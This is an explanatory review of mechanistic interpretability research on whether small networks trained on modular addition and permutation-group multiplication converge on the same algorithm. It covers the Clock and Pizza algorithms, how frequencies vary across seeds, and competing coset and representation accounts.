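# Do networks trained on the same algorithmic task converge on the same algorithm?

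## The question and the first algorithm found (to early 2023)

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody specifies the procedure the trained network uses to reach its answers, and two runs that start from different random weights could produce different procedures that give the same answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover these procedures from the weights, and one of its standing questions is whether separate runs produce the same one. Researchers have studied this question most closely on small tasks with exact rules, especially addition modulo a number, because they can check a proposed procedure against every possible input.

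Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if networks converge on the same algorithm, findings from small networks will carry over to the large ones in practical use. If networks do not converge, they argue, effort should go into automated tools that work directly on the models of real interest.

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them. Chughtai and colleagues trace the hypothesis to two earlier papers. *Convergent Learning* (2015), by Li and colleagues, began a line of work that compares the internal representations of separately trained networks. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah and colleagues, reported that many image-recognition networks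 have curve detectors in their early layers, built from analogous circuits. Statistical comparisons of representations can be hard to interpret, since two networks may have similar features in different forms. On a fully understood task, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each network with a known procedure.

Chughtai and colleagues also split the universality hypothesis in two. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained networks. Under weak universality, the networks all share the same underlying principles, but each implements them with a partly arbitrary selection of features and circuits. If only the weak form is true, researchers who take one network apart learn the family of possible solutions, but not which of them the next network contains.

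### The task and the networks

Modular addition is finding the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A network for this task takes in a and b and gives each candidate answer a score, called a logit. Its prediction is the candidate with the highest logit.

The network represents each input number by a learned vector, called an embedding. These vectors start out random, so at first nothing in them marks 4 as the neighbour of 3 and 5. Layers of neurons then process the embeddings. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it, often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also use attention, which lets one position in the input sequence gather information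 from other positions, weighted by what those positions contain. A number called the seed fixes a training run's random choices, including the initial weights.

Networks trained on this task often show a delay known as grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. The network soon gets every training example right but still fails on pairs it has not seen. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on those pairs climbs to nearly 100%.

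### The Clock

The first procedure that researchers recovered in full from such a network adds numbers by adding angles. Later papers call it the Clock. Let p be the modulus, pick a whole number k (the frequency), and set w = 2πk/p. The steps are then:

1. The embedding places each input on a circle, a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb). Moving from one number to the next turns the point by k/p of a full circle.
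2. The middle layers compute the point for the sum by the angle-addition identities, cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb. Wrapping round the modulus needs no extra work, because adding p to the sum adds k full turns.
3. The output layer gives candidate c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b)) cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) sin wc. For a given c the values cos wc and sin wc are constants, so a weighted sum suffices. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
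4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

Step 2 is the hardest because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which no weighted sum can do.

Take 10 + 3 modulo 12. With k = 1 each number is worth 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The angles add to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. Candidate 1 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 are only 30 degrees away and score 0.87. The right answer leads by just 0.13. With k = 5 each number is worth 150 degrees, which throws those neighbours to nearly the opposite side of the circle. Adding the two scores gives:

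| Candidates | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 and 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead has grown from 0.13 to 1. A single frequency does much worse with larger moduli. For modulus 113, a candidate 8 places from the right answer still scores 0.998 with k = 14, but it scores −0.990 with k = 35.

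The example also shows that "the same algorithm" could mean several things. Two networks agree in their outputs if they predict the same answer for every pair. They agree in general procedure if both place numbers on circles and read the answer from a direction. They may still compute different intermediate quantities. For example, the Pizza algorithm, found later in 2023, uses the midpoint of the two input points, while the Clock uses the sum of their angles. Two networks that both run the Clock may use different features, which in this case are frequencies. Networks with identical frequencies may still differ in their weights, with the computation spread over different neurons or more of them. Strong universality requires agreement at every level down to at least the frequencies. The weak form's requirements are less clear, since "the same underlying principles" could refer to the general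 procedure alone or to the intermediate quantities as well.

### The evidence from one transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network had 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads (separate attention units) and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The network generalised after roughly 10,000 epochs.

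Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a Fourier transform gives the size of each wave. In the trained embedding, only 6 of the 56 distinct frequencies had any notable size, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The map from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits over all pairs (a, b) and candidate answers c.

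The attention heads did part of the multiplication. The share of attention a head gave to a rather than b followed the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. The head multiplied this share by waves carried over from the inputs, which yields products like cos wa cos wb. Two heads did this, one for frequency 35 and one for 52. The other two mainly enlarged the embeddings, which leaves the products for the remaining three frequencies to the ReLU neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

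Good fits alone would not prove that the network relies on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations. They removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss, the error score that training reduces. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
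| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons' activity | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

The rows where the loss fell are the most informative, because if a network improves when researchers remove whatever their explanation leaves out, the removed part was probably noise. But removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply.

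Nanda and colleagues used the same tools to trace the training run, measuring the loss at each stage with only the five frequencies kept and again with only those five removed. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. The Clock formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, although accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution, and test performance jumped only then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports a matching explanation, in which a memorising and a generalising circuit coexist and the more efficient one displaces the other under weight decay. In the runs without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation, the network never generalised. Any convergence depends on training conditions of this kind.

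### What varied between runs

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds. By the same tests, all four networks ran the Clock, but each used a different set of frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31; 40, 44 and 53; 31, 45, 49 and 52; and 17, 32, 42 and 51. No frequency appeared in more than two of the five runs. The networks shared a procedure and intermediate quantities but differed in their features, as weak universality predicts.

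They found the same agreement in two-layer transformers, with moduli of 53 and 109, and when more of the data was used for training. They concluded that every network that generalised under weight decay used some variation of the algorithm. These networks kept between two and five frequencies. In one network with two frequencies, the predicted cosines explained 64% of the variance in the logits, compared with 84 to 99% in the others. All the networks were transformers of similar design, so the result provides little evidence about other architectures.

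Networks can learn the same algorithm but implement it differently in their neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, which determines how training distributes error signals over neurons and turns them into weight changes. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier computation. Under a standard rule, that computation occupied the equivalent of about 154 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the error signals were made equally large for every neuron, it occupied about 254. Sager and colleagues describe this as one algorithm in different circuits. Under a strict reading of strong universality, it would count as a failure to converge.

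### Which frequencies survive

If the frequencies differ by seed, something in the random initialization must determine them. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found experimentally that frequencies were more likely to survive if they had a larger initial signal in the embedding or larger initial gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights (*Survival of the Fittest Representation*).

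A mathematical account followed in 2026. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed a simpler network without attention. At the start a neuron's weights are a mixture of all frequencies. For each frequency, write α for the size of the wave in the neuron's input weights and φ for its phase (how far the wave is shifted), and β and ψ for the same things in its output weights. The proof uses neurons that square their input, and squaring a sum of waves in a and b produces a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The neuron therefore supports the right answer best when ψ = 2φ. With D = 2φ − ψ as the misalignment, early training follows approximately

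dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D and dβ/dt = p α² cos D.

Waves grow faster when they are larger or better aligned, and D drifts towards zero. The frequencies within a neuron do not affect one another at this stage, so the neuron's initial weights determine which frequency comes to dominate. If all frequencies start at equal size, the best-aligned one dominates with high probability.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on general groups, proved that for modular addition every frequency is equally likely to become dominant in a given neuron. This fits a symmetry of the task. When the modulus is prime, multiplying all the numbers by a fixed factor can turn any frequency into any other while leaving addition intact, so the task doesn't favor any frequency.

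The proofs assume squaring neurons and training on the full addition table, and the result can fail without the first assumption. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, showed that a lone ReLU neuron can start in a state where training switches it off for every input and freezes its weights with all frequencies equally strong. From other starting states, the neuron stays active but memorises a single sum. Such starts have positive probability. They limit the theorem more than they undermine the general picture, since a lone neuron cannot learn the task anyway and the ReLU networks that He and colleagues trained did settle into single frequencies.

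A larger gap in the theory is that it does not explain why the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues used only five frequencies. Frequencies compete separately within each neuron, and in the 512-neuron networks of He and colleagues, trained with modulus 23, each of the 11 possible frequencies won in at least one neuron. Weight decay may be part of the explanation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derived a threshold below which a neuron's fastest-growing frequency grows too slowly to stop weight decay from shrinking the neuron towards zero. In their experiments, most neurons did shrink away, and the few that grew were concentrated on one frequency. A frequency disappears from the whole network if it wins in none of the surviving neurons, but the theory does not yet predict how many frequencies such a transformer will keep.

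## Clock and Pizza: two algorithms from one training set (2023)

The transformers that Nanda and colleagues analyzed all had learned attention, which supplied some of the products that the Clock needs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared this design with one in which attention cannot multiply. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. Model A has constant attention, so the embeddings of a and b get the same weight whatever the two numbers are. Model B has ordinary learned attention. (The start of the paper's fourth section swaps the two labels by mistake.) Both models had 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs.

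Both models learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. Model B behaved roughly as the Clock predicts, but Model A did not.

### How the Pizza works

Constant attention can add the two embeddings but cannot multiply them. The Pizza therefore starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle. With w = 2πk/p as before, the steps are:

1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, exactly as in the Clock.
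2. Attention averages the two points. The midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) times the point (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)). Apart from a possible change of sign, its direction is half the angle of the sum. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are.
3. The neurons double the angle. They can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t (the error never exceeds 0.17). If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)). The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
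4. The output layer compares the result with each candidate c, as in the Clock. The score is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, a factor that makes the Pizza's confidence depend on the distance between the inputs.

Modulo 12 with k = 1, both 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 give 1. The numbers 7 and 6 sit at 210 and 180 degrees, so their midpoint lies near the rim in the direction of 195 degrees. The numbers 10 and 3 sit at 300 and 90 degrees, and their midpoint lies close to the centre, at 15 degrees. The two midpoints are in opposite slices of the pizza, but doubling either angle leads to 30 degrees, the position of 1. For 10 + 4 the inputs are exactly opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre itself, which has no direction, and every candidate scores 0. The correct answers score as follows:

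| Sum | Answer | Clock, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a second circle fixes the weak case. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer to 10 + 3 scores only 0.03 higher than its neighbours. When the network adds the scores from the k = 5 circle, where 10 and 3 are close together, the correct answer leads the next-highest-scoring answer by 0.61.

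The ordinary circles cannot add 10 and 4, because numbers that differ by 6 are opposite each other on every circle with an odd frequency, and 2 and 8 share a position on every circle with an even frequency. Zhong and colleagues found that Model A had further circles that can handle such pairs, which they call accompanying pizzas. An accompanying pizza embeds the inputs at twice the frequency, takes their midpoint and reads the answer from the opposite direction on the original circle. At k = 2, both 10 and 4 sit at 240 degrees, and the opposite direction, 60 degrees, is the position of 2 on the circle with k = 1. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so a few ordinary circles work for most pairs.

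Trained networks double the angle with many more neurons than the four absolute values above require. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how they do it in constant-attention transformers like Model A. Each neuron responds to the midpoint's position along one direction, with phase φ, and passes its output on with phase 2φ. (He and colleagues derived the same alignment from the training dynamics.) If the phases spread evenly round the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral with a known value:

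∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), taken over a full turn.

Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles' total area differed from the integral by 3 to 5%.

### The evidence from Model A

Zhong and colleagues tested their account by isolating one circle at a time, replacing the embedding with just two of its principal components (the directions along which its vectors vary most). For each of the three main circles in Model A, the Pizza formula then explained 99.2 to 99.3% of the variance in all the logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas overlap so much that the Clock formula would explain about 80% even for a perfect Pizza model, so the 75% doesn't measure how much of Model A was Clock.

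Model A's errors also occurred where the Pizza algorithm should fail. With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. Model B answered all pairs correctly with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

Removing only the accompanying circles from Model A's embedding lowered its accuracy to just 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early in training to cover the near-opposite pairs and that weight decay later prunes them. In another constant-attention network, whose training was stopped after 600 epochs, removing such a circle lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%.

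In the main network studied by Yip and colleagues, the Clock formula fitted the complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. This is because most neurons carried a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency. Like the accompanying pizza, this wave raises the correct answer's logit for near-opposite pairs, which makes the logits depend less on a − b. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the ReLU that acts as an absolute value, the Pizza formula fitted better, at 0.99 against 0.85. The second wave's effect may have remained stronger because they trained with a weight decay of 0.01, whereas Zhong and colleagues used 2. A network can therefore compute midpoints internally and still produce logits that look like the Clock's, so the logits alone are weak evidence about which algorithm produced them.

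### Two measures for sorting networks

To sort large numbers of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. For a triple (a, b, c), the gradient of c's logit with respect to a's embedding is the direction of change that raises the logit fastest. The measure is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the one for b's embedding, averaged over 100 random triples, so it equals 1 when the two always point the same way. In a Pizza, the logits depend only on the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are identical. In a Clock, they differ because the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. In an ideal Clock, the similarity for each pair is cos(w(a−b)), which averages 0, so Model B also differed noticeably from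 the ideal.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It would be 0 if the difference completely determined the correct logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. In the published version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues put typical Pizzas below 0.4 and typical Clocks above it. Where the two measures conflict, they use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock.

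Neither measure is a perfect detector. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) computed both for large numbers of trained networks and found that the values for constant and learned attention overlapped substantially. Gradient symmetricity separated the two designs better than the other measure, but it also failed in some cases.

### From Pizza to Clock

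Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate α to move between Models A and B. Each head uses the attention pattern αM + (1−α)J, where M is its learned pattern and J is all ones, so α = 0 gives Model A and α = 1 gives Model B. They trained one-layer transformers with α drawn at random between 0 and 1, first at a fixed width (the length of the embedding vectors) of 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512. The number of neurons grows with the width.

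Among networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates produced mostly Pizzas and high rates mostly Clocks. The boundary between them was nearly straight when attention rate was plotted against width, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate for Clocks to predominate. Zhong and colleagues explain this by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. An attention weight is a single number at any width, but the linear layers gain capacity as their vectors get longer, so extra width favours the Pizza, which relies on those layers. The explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it separately from the sweep.

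It does predict that a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with full attention. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers of width 1,024 at α = 1 and, after several tries, obtained one with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Both values indicate a Pizza, so learned attention allows a network to learn the Clock but does not force it to.

Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp, but they also describe it as continuous and suggest that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, running the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Networks can also mix the two algorithms temporarily during training. In one network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually disappeared. The transition still occurred after several design changes, including replacing the ReLU with a smoother activation function and using separate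 embeddings for the two inputs.

Besides attention, the way a network combines the two embeddings also matters. In networks without attention, concatenating the embeddings instead of adding them produced far higher distance irrelevance and more embeddings without circles. With concatenated inputs, each neuron can apply different weights to a and b.

### The networks without circles

Clock and Pizza describe only a minority of the networks that solved the task, and the plots of the transition leave out the rest. Zhong and colleagues counted the embeddings as circular in 34.31% of the one-layer transformers, and in 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. In the other networks, the principal components traced lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Including these networks in the plots made the boundary noisier, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis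 to future work.

The weight this deserves depends on the test for circularity. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of each of the first four principal components a single wave explains, and required the four values to average at least 99.5%. This cut-off is strict, because a network would fail even if three components were perfect waves and the fourth reached 97.9%.

Principal components can also miss circles that are present. When circles of different frequencies are about equally large, a component can mix waves from several of them, and the network then fails the test even though it has every circle. Plotting components that belong to different frequencies also produces the kind of looping curve that Zhong and colleagues saw. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* showed an embedding whose circles were much clearer after a Fourier transform than in its principal components. Some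 of the excluded networks may therefore have used ordinary circles, but the published percentages are not enough to determine how many.

### Architecture and seed

Zhong and colleagues conclude that a network trained on a familiar task will not necessarily learn the familiar algorithm. They attribute the variety of learned algorithms to small changes in hyperparameters (settings such as width and attention rate) and initializations. They recommend that researchers map which algorithms arise under which settings instead of describing a single solution.

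The evidence is stronger for the effect of architecture than for that of the seed. The balance between Pizza and Clock shifts steadily with attention rate and width. The seed's effect is harder to isolate in the sweep because nearly every run differed in both attention rate and seed. However, it took several tries to get a full-attention network that used Pizza, which suggests that the seed can decide the outcome in some settings.

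Yip and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training the constant-attention design with 151 different seeds. In 100 of the networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, as their account of the Pizza requires. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons broke this rule. The main frequencies were spread roughly evenly across the possible values. With constant attention, changing the seed mostly changed the frequencies and not the procedure, much as Nanda and colleagues had found for the Clock.

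If the two accounts of what each network computes are right, Clock and Pizza networks follow the same general procedure but compute different intermediate quantities. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that difference after finding the Pizza's disc of midpoints inside a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released.

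## Group multiplication: competing explanations of the same networks (2023–2025)

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. A group is a set with an associative rule, meaning (ab)c = a(bc), for combining any two members to get a member of the set. One member, the identity, leaves every other member unchanged, and each member has an inverse that undoes it. Researchers can use other groups to test whether the Clock is specific to addition or a special case of something more general. Between 2023 and 2025, three teams analyzed the same kind of network, trained on the same group, and published three different explanations.

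### Permutations, cosets and representations

The group at the centre of the dispute, S5, consists of the 120 permutations (reorderings) of five objects. Unlike in addition, the order in which permutations are combined matters. For example, if three cards are in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The networks therefore have separate embeddings for the left and right inputs.

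A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For three cards, "do nothing" and "swap the first two" form a subgroup, because combining them never moves the last card, C. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed group element gives a coset. For this subgroup, multiplying on one side groups the permutations by which card ends up last, and multiplying on the other side groups them by where card C ends up. Another important subgroup contains the even permutations, which take an even number of swaps. Its two cosets are the even permutations and the odd ones.

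A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For the reorderings of three cards, one choice is the 3×3 matrices that reorder the coordinates of a vector in the same way. These matrices don't change a vector whose coordinates are all equal, so the representation splits into a one-dimensional part that leaves every vector unchanged and a two-dimensional part. The two-dimensional part consists of the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle with one card at each corner. It can't be split further, so it is called an irreducible representation.

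S5 has seven irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices, and multiplying each matrix by the sign of its permutation gives a fourth representation, called standard-sign. The remaining three have dimensions 5, 5 and 6. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation made of rotation matrices.

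### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve group multiplication with matrices. Write ρ(a) for the matrix of element a. The steps are:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output layer gives candidate c the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which equals ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest for the identity matrix, and abc⁻¹ is the identity when c = ab.
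4. The network adds up the scores from several representations.

In the triangle example, the identity has trace 2, reflections have trace 0, and the other rotations have trace −1, so the correct answer gets the highest score. For the rotation matrices of modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock's score, so the Clock is this algorithm applied to addition.

The main evidence came from a network trained on S5 with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. The traces of two representations, sign and standard, explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. The neurons separated by representation, with 7 handling sign, 119 handling standard, and 2 always off. The ablations in the table also supported the account. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the 120 answers gives a loss of about 4.79.

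| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons' activity by the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the sign part of ρ(ab) from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard part of ρ(ab) from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove both representations' traces from the logits | 7.60 |

The evidence for the multiplication itself was weaker. Entries of ρ(ab) made up only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, while entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) made up 76.7%. Removing the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not hurt performance, so the network evidently relied on the entries of ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues explained how ReLU neurons produce the product, but only for one-dimensional representations, where each matrix is a single number.

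They then trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, using four seeds for each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, two dihedral groups (the symmetries of regular polygons), S5, S6 and the even permutations of five objects. They concluded that every network used the matrix algorithm, but the algorithm fit the addition networks less closely. When they kept only the predicted ρ(ab) terms in the networks without attention, the average loss fell for the other five groups but rose for the two addition tasks, from below 0.00002 to about 0.007 and 0.004. These losses are still small, but the increase means that the removed parts had helped the networks predict the answer.

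The representations varied from run to run. Over 50 seeds on S5, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often, standard-sign and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and the six-dimensional one never. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer low-dimensional representations, yet the five-dimensional ones appeared about as often as the four-dimensional standard-sign. The researchers interpreted the results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. In their view, the networks share a procedure and a kind of intermediate quantity, the matrix product, but differ in which representations they learn as features.

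### Tracking cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this setup for S5 and S6. They argued instead that the neurons track which cosets the inputs belong to and never multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

The simplest case is a sign neuron. It receives +1 from an even left permutation and −1 from an odd one, with the signs reversed for the right permutation. If both permutations have the same parity, the contributions cancel and the neuron outputs 0. If the left one is even and the right one is odd, the contributions add to 2 and the neuron fires. In the opposite case they add to −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. (The paper's numbered cases swap the last two conditions, but its diagram is correct.) The neuron therefore fires only when the product is odd, but an output of 0 doesn't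 determine the product's parity, since two of the three combinations that produce it give an even product and one gives an odd product.

Most neurons do something similar with larger sets of cosets. For example, with cards and positions numbered 1 to 5, a neuron might respond to whether card 5 ends up in position 1. The right permutation acts first and moves card 5 to some position j. The left permutation then moves the card in position i to position 1. Card 5 ends up there exactly when i = j.

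| Position (i for the left input, j for the right) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the left permutation | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution of the right permutation | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The 24 left permutations with the same i form a coset and all contribute the same amount, as do the 24 right permutations with the same j. The two contributions add up to 2(j − i), which is zero only if card 5 lands in position 1. The ReLU removes negative totals, so the neuron fires only when j is greater than i. A second neuron with all signs reversed fires when j is less than i. When either fires, card 5 cannot be in position 1, and the output layer favours the candidates that put another card there. Together, the 25 combinations of card and position identify every permutation.

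Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup (156 in S5 and 1,455 in S6) for the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's inputs. Their measure is the sum of the variances within each coset divided by the total variance, so it is 0 when a neuron's inputs are constant within each coset. Over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two reached 98% and 99%.

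They also changed the networks in ways whose effects the coset account predicts. Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions made no difference, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the average loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts an improvement because a single neuron can then detect both positive and negative totals.

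Much of the earlier evidence also fits this account. The logits would follow the traces even if the network only counted the cosets shared by ab and c. For cosets defined by a card and a position, the number of positions where the orders ab and c have the same card is exactly one more than the trace of the standard matrix for abc⁻¹. Neurons that are constant on cosets also tend to concentrate on a few representations, so Stander and colleagues expected ablating those representations to hurt performance under either account.

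They could not replicate two other findings. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the embeddings and output layer store representation matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them. They also reported a pattern that the matrix account does not predict. The output weights of neurons associated with the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, but the average was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, even though such neurons often share a representation.

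### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. For each representation, the network learns a finite set of vectors that the matrices only permute. In the standard representation of S5, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one per card. Each of the 120 matrices permutes these vectors differently.

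The circuit has one neuron (or a group of neurons acting as one) for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, and all of them share another vector a. For inputs x and y, it works as follows:

1. The left input contributes b·ρ(x)a and the right input contributes −a·ρ(y)b′.
2. The first term equals a·ρ(x⁻¹)b. The matrices ρ(x⁻¹) and ρ(y) carry b and b′ to members of the set. If both land on the same member, the contributions cancel and the neuron is silent. This happens when ρ(xy) carries b′ to b.
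3. A neuron that fires adds a multiple of −b·ρ(z)b′ to the score of each candidate z. This penalises most heavily the candidates that carry b′ to b.
4. The neurons that would penalise the right answer xy most heavily are the silent ones. Wu and colleagues proved that, for some representations including the standard one, the right answer's total score is therefore the highest.

In the card example, the 25 pairs of vectors correspond to the 25 combinations of card and position. The levels 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the products of a with the five vectors. The contributions cancel in the right cases because both sides use the same a.

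A neuron of this kind has both properties reported earlier. Its weights come from the entries of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Conversely, any embedding weights with both properties must have this form. The new information is how a neuron's input and output weights fit together and how the neurons combine.

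The circuit also explains why networks in the 50-seed experiment learned the standard representation far more often than standard-sign, even though the two have the same dimension. The smallest set for standard has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for standard-sign has 10 vectors, so its circuit needs 100. The six-dimensional representation, which no network learned, would require 400.

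### Testing an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account with compact proofs, on the reasoning that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and computes the margin by which its logit for the right answer exceeds the others. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin exceeds that bound for a pair of inputs, the real network must answer that pair correctly. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be weaker.

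The idealised circuit is symmetric because its score for z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so a run on one pair gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs. On 100 networks trained on S5, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. A similar program based on the coset account gave no accuracy guarantee for any of them.

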